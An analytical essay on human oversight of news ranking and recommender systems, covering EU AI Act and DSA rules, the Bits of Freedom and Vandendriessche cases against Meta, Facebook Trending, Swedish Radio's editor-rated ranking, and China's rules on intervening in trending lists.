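The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, state that a general recommender system that also recommends political content should not count as high-risk, even though the Commission accepts that such systems can influence political opinions. Classification depends on the purpose that the provider gives the system, including in its advertising. Whether the system actually sways anyone is "immaterial", so a voter advice tool is high-risk even if it changes nobody's mind.

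| System | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General feed that includes political posts | No | Its purpose is not to influence votes |
| AI that targets and delivers political ads | Yes | Its purpose is to influence voters |
| AI tool that matches voters with parties | Yes | Its recommendations can steer voters |
| Campaign chatbot that argues for a candidate | Yes | It exists to persuade voters |
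| Election authority's neutral chatbot on where and when to vote | No | It only informs |
| AI that drafts slogans for party staff to review and deliver | No | It only helps prepare the material |

Adding a human reviewer would not by itself move any of these systems out of the high-risk class, because the draft requires human oversight of systems in that class.

No final version of the guidelines appears to have come out by early December 2026. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), said in September that the Commission would adopt one by the end of the year. EPD welcomed most of the draft but wants the high-risk class to include recommender and moderation systems that a platform has specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. The draft mentions specialised recommender systems only in connection with political advertising.

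For example, a platform might lower the ranking of every post about candidates in the two weeks before a vote and say that it wanted to reduce harassment. The platform would know that this changes what millions of voters see. The draft doesn't make clear whether the stated purpose would be enough to keep the system out of the high-risk class.

### What the DSA requires of ranking

The main EU law on ranking is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 27, online platforms must set out in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily where the ranked items appear. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests.

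The very large services must also assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks they create, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and elections. They must then act against those risks, which can include changing the ranking, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Omnibus makes these duties the "first point of entry" for assessing AI embedded in such services, though the EU's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

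The Commission does enforce the duty to assess risks. In July 2026, according to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, it preliminarily found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had not adequately assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations.

These are forms of system-level oversight, but the DSA does not require a trained person who can override the ranking. The nearest equivalent is the compliance officer that each very large service must have. This officer is independent of the operational staff, reports to senior management, and must make sure the company identifies its risks and acts on them, but does not need to have any control over the feed.

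A good risk assessment might reveal that the misinformation classifier often mistakes local health warnings for rumours, and engineers might then retrain it. That could protect the next parent who posts a water test, but it would come too late for the first one. (A single demotion is a matter for the DSA's rules on appeals and Article 22 of the GDPR, which come up below with the court cases on hidden demotion.)

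### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

A Dutch case tested how much control the DSA gives users. In September 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam, in a fast-track procedure before that October's parliamentary election. Facebook and Instagram had a feed without profiling, but Bits of Freedom argued that it was hard to find and lacked functions of the normal feed, and that the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section.

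On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. The judges reasoned that Meta could not treat moving around the app as a deliberate decision to return to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue". They ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice when the user changes section or closes the app, and to make the option directly accessible on the home pages and in the short-video sections where it had been hard to reach.

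Meta said it could not make the changes in the two weeks it had and would need six to twelve months. It got an extension to 31 December and introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, more than two months after the election that had made the case urgent. Fabbri reports that about 4% of users still had the old interface in mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

Meta also appealed, but the day before the hearing it withdrew most of its objections and contested only procedural points, chiefly whether the matter was urgent. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law. If Meta wins, Dutch users may return to the version used in the rest of the EU.

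Checking that Meta obeyed took months. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) describes repeated testing of the apps with help from users, lawyers and technical experts. Meta often shows different groups different versions of a screen to see which works better, so testers who saw the wrong interface could not tell whether the cause was an experiment, a bug or a refusal to comply. In August 2026 the group concluded that Meta seemed to be following all the orders, although the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. This is the judgement of the claimant, which had little reason to favour Meta.

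The ruling gives control to users instead of staff. A user can change their feed at once without permission, but the change affects only that user's feed. Users also can't see what the ranking has held back, so they may not know there is anything to correct. A neighbour who follows the parent and switches to a feed of followed accounts would probably see the post about the school's water, unless the platform applies its misinformation score in that feed too. Article 38 does not rule that out, because scoring a post does not require profiling the reader. Switching feeds would not help neighbours who don't follow the parent.

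It is also unclear how many people will use the option, and Fabbri does not answer this. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for contractors to help study how often users change their recommendation settings. If one user in twenty switches, the other nineteen still get the same profiled feed with the same mistakes.

The case did work, though slowly, as outside oversight of a company. A court and a small campaign group changed the design of two of the largest platforms for a whole country, and somebody checked that the change had happened. The DSA's yearly reports do not by themselves provide evidence that such a change has been made.

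### What the Council of Europe and UNESCO ask for

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has addressed ranking in two non-binding recommendations. In 2018, in a recommendation on media pluralism, it asked governments to encourage platforms to be more open about how they distribute content, and to assess how this affects the diversity of what people see. In 2020, in a recommendation on algorithmic systems, it asked companies to keep human reviewers available to people who want to contest a decision.

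UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, takes a broader view. Its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI defines human oversight to include "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. Its 2023 guidelines for digital platforms call for regular outside audits of moderation tools and recommender systems, including checks for bias across languages.

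Public oversight seems to suit a feed better than one employee with a stop button, because the hardest questions about ranking are about what people ought to see, and a platform's staff have no special right to settle them. An audit across languages could also catch bias against a dialect. But neither organisation can fine a platform that ignores its advice.

### Should feeds have been high-risk?

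The main argument for Parliament's version is that a very large platform's feed reaches far more voters than any voter advice tool, and a test based on intention leaves out most of that influence. High-risk status would also have required platforms to design their ranking systems for oversight before launch and to appoint trained people with the authority to intervene, neither of which the DSA requires. Parliament's text presented compliance with the AI Act as a way to help platforms meet their DSA duties on systemic risk.

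Opponents can reply that two sets of rules for the same feed would mean more paperwork and possibly conflicting instructions. They can also defend the test of intention as practical, because a provider knows what it built a system for but can hardly know before launch whether the system will affect an election. Article 14 also fits a feed much less well than it fits some other uses that are high-risk, because nobody can meaningfully reconsider one ranking out of a billion the way an employer can reconsider a rejected job application. Green's objection applies here too, since a platform might appoint a manager and write a manual but change nothing else.

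A legal duty to have staff who can override the ranking of news could also threaten free expression, because it would give governments an identifiable person to pressure. Platforms already employ people who can override rankings, but the duty might make that power easier to abuse.

The argument that the high-risk rules suit news feeds poorly is strong against overriding single rankings but much weaker against the rest of Articles 14 and 26. Monitoring, a tested fallback and a named person who can halt a harmful ranking change would all be useful on a large platform. Leaving feeds off the high-risk list therefore probably sacrificed some useful oversight, though less than the length of Article 14 might suggest. The Commission could recover part of it without reopening the AI Act by expecting these three measures from very large platforms under the DSA. It could also accept EPD's proposal on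 systems tuned for elections, where the platform has made a deliberate choice about political content and is least able to argue that any influence is accidental.

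## Editors and ranking algorithms: Facebook Trending and Swedish Radio

Facebook and the public broadcaster Swedish Radio both chose to put editors into a ranking system, whereas China requires some platforms to involve people in ranking. Facebook hired people to approve the topics that its software proposed for a list called Trending. Swedish Radio asks its editors to rate every news story, and software turns the ratings into a running order.

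### Facebook Trending

Facebook launched Trending in January 2014 as a short list of topics beside the news feed. Software picked out words and phrases that people were suddenly mentioning more than usual. Curators, many of them young journalists who worked for outside contractors, checked whether each candidate matched a real news event. If it did, they approved it, named it and wrote a short description. Software then chose which of the approved topics each user saw. Curators could also "inject" a topic the software had missed, or exclude one that duplicated another or wasn't news.

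In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published accounts by former curators of Facebook's Trending section. One of them, a conservative, said colleagues had routinely kept out topics that interested conservatives, such as the politicians Mitt Romney and Rand Paul. Some said managers had told them to inject topics that were not popular enough to trend. Others denied deliberately suppressing conservative news. Facebook investigated and told the chairman of the US Senate's commerce committee that it had found no evidence of systematic political bias. It said its curators had approved liberal and conservative topics at almost identical rates, but it could not rule out isolated improper actions or unintentional bias.

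Equal approval rates for liberal and conservative topics don't rule out bias by the curators. Suppose the software proposed 100 topics of each kind and the curators approved 60 of each. If 60 of the liberal topics and 75 of the conservative ones were real news, the curators wrongly rejected at least 15 conservative topics. To find such errors, someone would have to judge a sample of the proposed topics again without knowing the curators' decisions.

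The curators' instructions could also have produced a slant without any curator intending one. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook's Trending News Is a Total Mess*, curators had to favour a list of outlets that included the New York Times and Time, and to avoid sites such as Breitbart and The Blaze, both conservative. Such a rule keeps out many hoaxes, but it also makes it harder for stories covered mainly by conservative sites to trend. After the investigation, Facebook said it would stop using lists of outlets to validate topics.

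On Friday 26 August 2016 Facebook announced that people would no longer write the descriptions. It also laid off the 26 curators and copyeditors, according to a Quartz report cited by Sophos News (2016). That weekend Trending featured a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. Engadget's *Facebook highlights false news story in its trending topics* (2016) reported that the story stayed up for hours. Facebook apologised on the Monday.

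People were still screening topics when Facebook Trending promoted a hoax soon after its staff was cut. The Star-Advertiser's *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* reports that Facebook told CBS News its editors had mistakenly thought the story was legitimate. TechSpot describes the remaining staff as a small group of engineers who checked newsworthiness and kept out popular topics such as #lunch. It also quotes Facebook's explanation that the story got through because of the number of relevant articles and posts. That number is a poor test for detecting hoaxes, because a successful hoax also generates many articles and posts.

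The timing suggests that the old team had been stopping stories like this one, and Poynter (2016) reported in October that hoaxes kept getting into Trending. But there seems to be no published count of the hoaxes that the old curators let through, so we can't say how much worse the problem got. Within a few months, Facebook also changed the staff, their instructions, the lists of outlets and the descriptions. Dropping the descriptions may have mattered more than it seems, because people have to read a story before they can summarise it. The episode is decent evidence that experienced editors with rules about sources catch hoaxes, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the editors and how much from the rules.

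We can learn even less from it about political bias. Anyone could see that the Kelly story was false, but outsiders have no way to notice when a curator rejects a topic. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018, saying that it accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers on average.

### How Swedish Radio turns ratings into an order

Swedish Radio publishes about 350 short news clips a day from 33 newsrooms. Editors used to order the clips on its websites and app playlists by hand, moving stories up and down all day. In September 2020 its local newsrooms began to leave this job to software, as Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, explains. Olle Zachrison then ran the broadcaster's digital news development. Before publication, an editor rates each clip on three things:

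- **News value** is light, standard, large or extraordinary. The checklist behind it includes whether the story affects many people and whether Swedish Radio is first to report it, according to Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*.
- **Public-service value** depends on qualities such as whether the reporter was on location, whether affected people speak, and whether the story covers a neglected area.
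- **Lifespan** is short for a traffic jam, long for an investigation and standard for most other stories.

The software combines the ratings into a score, which starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. News value and freshness count most, and public-service value raises the score further, according to *tech-i* (2021), the European Broadcasting Union's technology magazine.

In Zachrison's example, a significant story starts with 25 points and drops behind a new standard story a couple of hours later. The other numbers below are invented. Suppose a large story starts with 20 points and a standard one with 15, and public-service value adds at most 5 points. A story with a short lifespan then loses 5 points an hour, one with a standard lifespan loses 3, and one with a long lifespan loses 1.

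| Story | Ratings | Score at 08:00 | Score at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents at a school describe learning of lead in its water | Large, 5 public-service points, standard lifespan | 25 | 16 |
| Lorry crash closes a motorway | Large, no public-service points, short lifespan | 20 | 5 |
| Council changes the bus timetable (published at 11:00) | Standard, 2 public-service points, standard lifespan | – | 17 |

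At 08:00 the school story leads. By 11:00 the bus timetable has overtaken it by a point, which many editors would think wrong. The duty editor could have prevented this by giving the school story a long lifespan, which would have left it with 22 points. Managers could instead double the public-service points for all stories, which would give the school story 21 points at 11:00 and the timetable 19. The first change affects one clip, while the second affects the order of every playlist from then on and is a simple case of system-level oversight.

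The ratings only help if editors use the whole scale. Zachrison reported in 2020 that local desks rated most stories "standard". If the editor had rated the school story "standard", it would have had 11 points at 11:00, well behind the bus story. If nearly every clip has the same ratings, the software puts the newest first, and the editors have almost no effect on the order even though they have assessed every story.

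### What changed for listeners and reporters

The only audience figure that seems to be public comes from *Technology and values aligned* (Kocik, 2023), an interview with Zachrison on a software company's blog. Stories with Swedish Radio's public-service qualities reportedly got 28% more engagement. The algorithm places these stories higher, and people tend to play what is near the top, so the figure doesn't show that listeners prefer them. To separate preference from placement, Swedish Radio could leave out the public-service points for a random group of users and compare what they play with what other users play. There appears to be no published result on whether listeners now hear a wider range of places or voices.

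The evidence about the reporters is better. Swedish Radio's own evaluation found that they left the office more often. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an outside study based on fieldwork at the broadcaster between 2018 and 2023, also found less desk-bound reporting. It concludes that the system's main effects on the organisation came more from its categories, from which reporters learned what kind of work the broadcaster valued, than from the automatic sorting.

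Reporters can also learn to satisfy the categories. The study describes them working to produce sounds that convey place and presence. *Spellistejournalistik*, a dissertation on the same newsroom, found that managers encouraged shorter news with more appealing background sound, partly because they pictured digital listeners as distracted. It argues that this often blurs the line between public-service and commercial practice. The 2020 criteria also gave credit for conveying strong emotions, which critics of commercial feeds complain about. But the dissertation notes that most commercial media automate their news flows with data on audience behaviour, whereas Swedish Radio uses its editors' classifications.

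The stored ratings show what editors judged important, so Swedish Radio could use them to check whether some desks rate certain subjects too low. The 2026 study found that managers used the data to audit newsrooms continuously and to intervene in their work. This makes the system easier to correct, but it may also lead editors to give the ratings they think their managers want.

### Approving results or supplying the values

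When a Trending curator rejected a hoax, that removed one topic from the list. The software kept looking for sudden spikes in mentions, so the next hoax would reach the queue in the same way unless engineers used the rejection to change the software. After Facebook dismissed the curators, little of their judgement remained in the system.

Swedish Radio's software cannot place a clip without an editor's rating, which is part of the clip's score. In Baum and Laux's terms, these editors are therefore in the loop, as the Trending curators were. But rating a clip before publication does not involve checking the resulting order. An editor in Malmö may sensibly rate a murder story as large without knowing that three other newsrooms have just done the same and that the national playlist now opens with four murder stories.

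Someone has to look at the ranked list to catch problems in it. Sveriges Radio's *Public service-redovisning 2025* (2026), the broadcaster's annual report on its public duties, describes a desk, staffed day and night, that runs the app's start page and is responsible for how the app presents all content. About 40 people around the country also work on a desk for digital local news. According to the Reuters Institute's *How Swedish Radio balances AI and journalism without falling for hype*, editors' ratings still order the news playlists. Swedish Radio therefore seems to have people both rating stories and overseeing how the app presents them, although it doesn't report how often the desk changes what the software would have shown.

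Swedish Radio has a much easier task than Facebook. Its 350 clips a day come to about 11 per newsroom, and its own journalists have checked them before the software ranks them. The absence of a scandal like the Kelly story is therefore weak evidence for its ranking method. A social network cannot have editors rate every post. It could have them rate outlets or topics, but it would then face the same problem Facebook had in 2016, because somebody would have to explain why Breitbart scores lower than Time.

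Editors' ratings are best suited to systems that give everyone roughly the same list. *Designing What's News*, a study of a newsroom introducing personalised news, describes editors who worried about losing control as they struggled to build timeliness and local relevance into the algorithm.

A group of European public broadcasters has partly reversed the Swedish arrangement by having a model rate stories and editors select them. Their Public Service Algorithm, which YEP News describes, uses a large language model to process every article in a shared news hub and pick out those that match values such as diversity and in-depth analysis. This saves editors from reading everything, but, as with any targeted review, they will probably miss good stories that the model overlooks unless they also read a random sample of the rest.

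### Can people make a ranking worse?

Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, argue that human oversight brings its own risks to recommender systems. Their main concern is "cascade" failures, in which several apparently trivial errors compound into a large one. People often judge the quality of data or search results early in the process, so their mistakes can spread. For example, raters who don't know a dialect might mark posts in it as low quality. The system learns to show those posts less, fewer people respond to them, and the weak response seems to confirm the ratings. By the time somebody notices, it may be hard to trace the problem back to the raters.

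Kennedy and colleagues also doubt that people will reliably put the public's interest first. They cite research on other algorithmic decisions in which overseers were right only about half the time, mainly because they were trying to serve their organisation's goals. They add that human attention on social media is scarce and goes disproportionately to high-value accounts.

Their three-page position paper contains no experiment and does not compare systems that have people in the loop with systems that don't, so it is open to a fairly strong objection. Software that learns only from clicks also has feedback loops, and a classifier can misjudge a dialect as easily as a person can. Removing the raters would remove one source of error, but also some of the people who might notice errors from other sources.

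A second editor could also check the raters' work by rating a sample of items without seeing the first rating, which would reveal desks or individuals who consistently differ from the rest. Like UNESCO's guidelines, Mozilla Foundation's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* recommends outside audits of recommender systems. It also recommends making the audit reports public and giving outside researchers access to platforms' data. It does not directly address the argument of Kennedy and colleagues, but such audits could detect bias from either people or software.

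Kennedy and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they ask designers to examine the human role more carefully, not abolish it. They are less optimistic about finding cascades in a running system, and the difficulty depends on the design. Swedish Radio's product owner half-jokes that anyone who studied basic maths at high school could understand its algorithm. Staff can trace a badly placed clip to its ratings, and a mistaken rating matters less each hour as the score falls. A neural network trained on years of ratings could keep repeating the same mistake, and staff would find it much harder to work out which ratings had caused it.

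## China's rule that people must intervene in ranking

Chinese law requires companies to have people help decide what a ranking system shows, as Facebook and Swedish Radio chose to do. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued the requirement at the end of 2021 as part of provisions on algorithmic recommendation. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022, and China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) lists them as still valid. They cover personalised feeds, search filters, ranked lists and most other ways software selects information for users.

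### What the provisions require

Article 11 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina translation, 2022) requires providers to set up "mechanisms for manual intervention and autonomous user choice". They must also actively present information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in hot-search terms, in lists of topics and in pop-up windows. In most of these places, many people see the same few items, so a small team can cover them.

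Article 7 requires specialised staff in numbers suited to the size of the service, and Article 8 requires regular checks of the models, the data and the results. A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register within ten working days of its launch and file a self-assessment of its algorithm. If the papers are complete, the regulator must register the service within 30 working days and publish a registration number. As written, registration is a check on paperwork, and a company doesn't need anyone to approve its ranking.

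Providers must give users either an option that ignores their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users can also delete the tags that the system uses to describe them. The EU similarly requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. These controls don't affect a trending list that is the same for everyone.

Article 14 complicates Article 11's duty to intervene. It forbids providers from using algorithms to block information, manipulate lists of topics or control hot searches to influence public opinion or evade supervision. The Chinese original, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), uses the same word for intervention, *ganyu*, in both articles. An editor who holds a topic in place does it through the software, which weakens any argument that Article 11 is about people and Article 14 about software. In practice, the same act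 is probably required when it promotes what the authorities want people to see, and forbidden when it serves the company or a paying client.

The fines are small. Breaking Article 14, for example, can bring a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and only if the case is serious or the company refuses to correct the problem. Weibo, a microblogging service with 551 million monthly users, took in 100,000 yuan about every five minutes in the third quarter of 2026, going by the revenue on DoNews' *微博* (Weibo) page. Article 11 has no fine of its own, and the authorities punish breaches of it under other laws. A platform has more to fear from being ordered to suspend its trending list, as Weibo has been.

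### Weibo's hot-search list

Weibo's hot-search list shows the top 50 topics of the moment. In August 2021, after users suspected that places on it were for sale, the company said that the list reflected users' real behaviour, as Zhang (2021) reported in *Weibo Denies Top 50 List Is Commercially Manipulated*. It also published a formula:

heat = (searches + discussion + reads) × interaction rate

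Discussion counts posts and reposts, and the interaction rate measures how active people are on the topic's results page. The formula has no term for an editor's judgement, but people can affect the list in other ways.

People can pin items above a ranking. In January 2018 Weibo closed its Hot Search list for a week after state media complained that the company had failed to censor vulgar and pornographic material. When the list returned, a state media article called "Rural Revitalization in the New Era" sat above the ranking, and one user complained that Hot Search "isn't much fun anymore", according to South China Morning Post's *Microblogging site Weibo reveals big changes after government rebuke*.

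Someone also seems to keep some topics at particular ranks. In *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, Cui and Kertész (2022) recorded the list every five minutes from May to September 2020 and counted the different topics that appeared at each rank. Without intervention, this count should change smoothly from one rank to the next, but it dropped sharply at ranks 8, 16, 28 and 33, so some topics must have stayed at those ranks unusually long. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation where a topic at a chosen rank could be displaced only by one whose score was higher by a set margin.

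New topics also almost stopped appearing between midnight and 7 a.m., a much sharper drop than users' activity would explain. Topics that stayed for more than two hours at ranks 8, 28 and 33 were disproportionately international, and most of the international ones were about politics. One topic that left the list from rank 33 was Britain's suspension of its extradition treaty with Hong Kong.

Cui and Kertész can't tell who intervened or why. They think it was most likely the platform, because an outsider with a network of fake accounts would struggle to place topics at exact ranks. Their data predate the 2022 provisions, so they can't show what Article 11 changed. The evidence that topics were removed is even weaker. Some celebrity topics entered at a high rank and soon vanished, but either deletion by staff or the end of paid promotion could explain this.

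There appears to be no public record of who orders a particular topic up or down, but the general lines of responsibility are clearer. The CAC's 2018 rules for microblogs, *微博客信息服务管理规定*, require each service to have a chief-editor system and to maintain "correct" guidance of public opinion. Sixth Tone's *Authorities Put 7-Day Freeze on Weibo's 'Hot Topics'* reports that in June 2020 the CAC summoned Weibo's representatives and had the list frozen for a week, for reasons that included "disrupting online communication order". In March 2026 Weibo's executive chief editor, Yu Qi, spoke at a forum about making "positive energy" stories livelier and more persuasive, according to Wang and Wang (2026), in *聚势赋能 共创繁荣网络内容生态*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The forum's hosts included the CAC and the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, according to Global Times' *2026 China Internet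 Media Forum opens in Zhengzhou, Henan* (2026). An editor in that position would rarely need an order about a particular topic to know what the regulator wants.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator told major platforms to publish the purpose and basic workings of their recommendation algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). Caixin's *China's Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025) reports that in September the authorities penalised five platforms over their trending lists: the social network Xiaohongshu on the 11th, Weibo and the video platform Kuaishou on the 20th, and the news app Toutiao and Alibaba's UC Browser on the 23rd.

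The regulator punished Weibo and Kuaishou for letting celebrity gossip and trivial content fill their lists. Luo and Li (2025), in *Platforms punished for lack of oversight*, list the measures as warnings, a deadline for fixing the problem, and holding the people responsible to account. The regulator's complaint was therefore that people had intervened too little. Gossip may well have been what users searched for most, and if so, the software had ranked it correctly by Weibo's own formula.

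The Internet Society of China's *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025), an industry standard that took effect in December 2025, describes the reviewers' work in more detail. It requires social media and search platforms to have people monitor and review their trending lists, and to reduce a topic's prominence if a complaint about it proves justified. It also recommends filtering out a list of negative content, including content that policy documents consider unsuitable for large-scale publicity, so reviewers should keep even some lawful topics off the trending lists. Kuaishou and an Alibaba company, both subject to the September penalties, helped to draft the standard.

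The mid-2026 campaigns seem to have targeted creators more than rankings. New rules in June banned 11 kinds of online activity, as Zheng (2026) reports in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*. In July the CAC announced that platforms had removed more than 241,000 short videos in about two months for breaking labelling rules, according to 钛媒体's (TMTPost's) *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台*. Many of the CAC's examples were staged scenes that creators had passed off as real, such as fake appeals for sick children.

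### The government's reasons and the critics' reading

Much of the 2022 text protects users in ways few people would object to. It bans models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and it bans fake likes and accounts. It also has articles on children, fraud against older people, the pay of workers who get jobs through an app, and charging customers different prices based on their habits.

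Chinese researchers also make a reasonable case for regulating trending lists. Wu and Wang (2025), in *From Public Images to Algorithmic Commodities*, argue that platforms trade users' attention through algorithms that outsiders can't inspect. They want platforms to label paid positions. *On the Prevention of Trending Topic Manipulation and Cyberbullying* (2025) describes how lists can feed harassment, such as by naming a target, spreading a rumour or presenting a scapegoat. A reviewer who removed such a topic quickly would spare the person targeted much of the harm.

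But controlling opinion is also one of the stated aims. Wu and Wang also worry that the lists undermine the principle that the Party controls the media. When the provisions came out, an expert quoted by 中国电子报 (China Electronics News, 2022) listed ideology, along with fairness and ethics, among the risks companies should assess. Article 13 bans fake news and also bans spreading news from outlets outside a range set by the state.

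Critics see the campaigns against celebrity gossip and pessimism as censorship. Human Rights Watch (2017) used that word when the authorities closed dozens of celebrity gossip accounts in June 2017. In September 2025 the CAC began a two-month campaign against content that incites antagonism or amplifies pessimism. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) lists talk of family trauma and mockery of "bizarre bosses" among the content that counted as negative.

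The critics have the stronger argument about Article 11, because the protective aims can be met without it. A switch-off option and a ban on addictive design work without anyone choosing which values appear on the front page. Stopping rumours does require people to judge content, but they have to judge whether a claim is true, and a true claim can be negative. If the parent's post about lead in the school's water began to trend, a reviewer checking for rumours would phone for the test results, while a reviewer looking for positive energy could take the post down without checking whether it was true.

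### Why effectiveness is not enough

Chinese trending lists do well on most of the five questions that any organisation claiming human oversight should be able to answer.

| Question | Answer for a Chinese trending list |
|---|---|
| Who oversees it? | Specialised reviewers and, on microblogs, a chief editor |
| What do they see? | The whole list, and topics that users report |
| What can they change? | Whether a topic appears, and how high |
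| When can they change it? | While people are still looking at it |
| What record proves it? | Logs that the authorities can demand, but no public list of interventions |

This is more direct power over ranking than EU law requires anyone to have over a news feed. Whether the oversight is effective depends on who decides what an error is. Suppose software lists 100 topics in a day, including ten false rumours and ten true reports that embarrass officials, and reviewers remove nine of each. A regulator who wanted all 20 gone would conclude that the reviewers had corrected 90% of the errors. A reader who wanted accurate news would count ten errors before the review and ten after it, since one rumour remains and nine true reports are missing.

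Sterz and colleagues' requirement of fitting intentions rules out a reviewer who cares only about pleasing the regulator, but it is less help with one who sincerely believes that a calm, cheerful list is best for everybody. Outsiders cannot inspect a reviewer's intentions, so a definition of meaningful oversight also needs conditions that they can check.

One such condition is a statement of whose interests the overseer serves, specific enough for someone to show that a decision went against them. "Remove claims that are false and could injure people" is specific enough, but "Uphold mainstream values" is not, because almost any removal can satisfy it.

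The overseer also needs enough independence from the government and the platform's owners that no official or executive can punish an editor over a particular story. Nobody is fully independent, and Swedish Radio, as a public broadcaster, has public duties too. In September 2025 the authorities came close to punishing editors in this way when they penalised companies for the topics on their lists and wanted the people responsible held to account. Independence from the state alone would not be enough, since Facebook could dismiss its curators within months of a political row.

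Finally, the public needs a record of interventions. For each topic that people pinned, held, lowered or removed, it would give the time, the rule they applied and whether an outside body had requested the change. Cui and Kertész had to poll Weibo's list every five minutes for four months to infer that somebody was probably holding topics at four ranks. With such a record, they could have found this out in an afternoon. The record would need some exceptions, because publishing the name of a harassment victim would repeat the harm. A government could also publish a complete record of what it suppressed and keep suppressing it, so the record is useful only where people are free to object to what it shows.

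## Hidden demotion in court: when a person must be involved

Courts in Belgium and the Netherlands have had to decide what counts as human involvement when a platform secretly reduces someone's reach. They started from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which generally bars organisations from making decisions about people solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

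Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the affected person, authorised by law, or based on that person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So a platform can involve a human before a demotion takes effect, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or automate the demotion and provide a human afterwards for anyone who objects.

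In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that this person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A "token gesture" does not count. These requirements roughly match what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team had made the decisions, but the court found their part little more than symbolic.

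Often the software only produces a score, and somebody else acts on it. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered such a case, involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting their score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might cover a misinformation score that moderators nearly always follow, even if they must click "confirm" on every post. But the ruling concerned credit and two separate companies, so it's uncertain how far it extends to a platform's own staff. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, as it was for the Spanish police who used Viogén.

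### Vandendriessche v. Meta

Tom Vandendriessche is a Belgian member of the European Parliament for Vlaams Belang, a Flemish nationalist party. In February 2021 Meta restricted his Facebook page for what it considered repeated breaches of its rules. He had posted pictures of the Saint Nicholas character Zwarte Piet in blackface, and had eight times posted a photo of a Nazi book burning without comment. The average reach of his posts fell from about 54,400 people in January to about 2,700 in March. Meta said the restriction lasted until the end of the year.

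Meta told the Hof van beroep Gent (2024), the court of appeal in Ghent, that a human reviewer had made the final decision on every sanction. The judges reasoned that Meta should then have had evidence of this for each one. Meta produced it only for the removal of a book-burning photo on 22 February 2021, so they concluded that it had imposed the other sanctions without human intervention. They did not have to consider whether reviewers were competent or had looked closely at those sanctions, because Meta could not show that anyone had reviewed them. People may have reviewed some of them without Meta keeping a record, but this possibility did not change the court's conclusion.

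The court treated demotion as more serious than removal. It held that taking down individual posts and putting warnings on the page did not significantly affect Vandendriessche, but that the demotion did, because it greatly reduced the reach of his posts and Facebook is a very important medium for a politician. Although a removed post reaches nobody, the demotion affected everything on the page for ten months rather than a single post.

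On this reasoning, Article 22 probably wouldn't help the parent whose single post about lead in the school's water lost most of its audience, but it might well help a local newspaper if a platform demoted its whole page for months.

Meta lost because it had not provided the safeguards that come with the contract exception, not because it had used automation. Vandendriessche could object to some of the other sanctions, but nothing showed that he could object to the demotion. His lawyers had written to Meta, but that did not amount to a right to contest the decision and get a new one. The court accepted that the exception itself applied, because Meta needed automated decisions to enforce its rules and keep its services safe. It also found that Meta had acted on breaches of its rules and not on Vandendriessche's political opinions.

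Meta's privacy policy, 148 pages long in Dutch, also failed to mention automated decision-making. For that reason the court found even the removals unlawful, although it agreed that most of the removed posts had broken Facebook's rules. The main exception was a post in which Vandendriessche condemned a terrorist murder.

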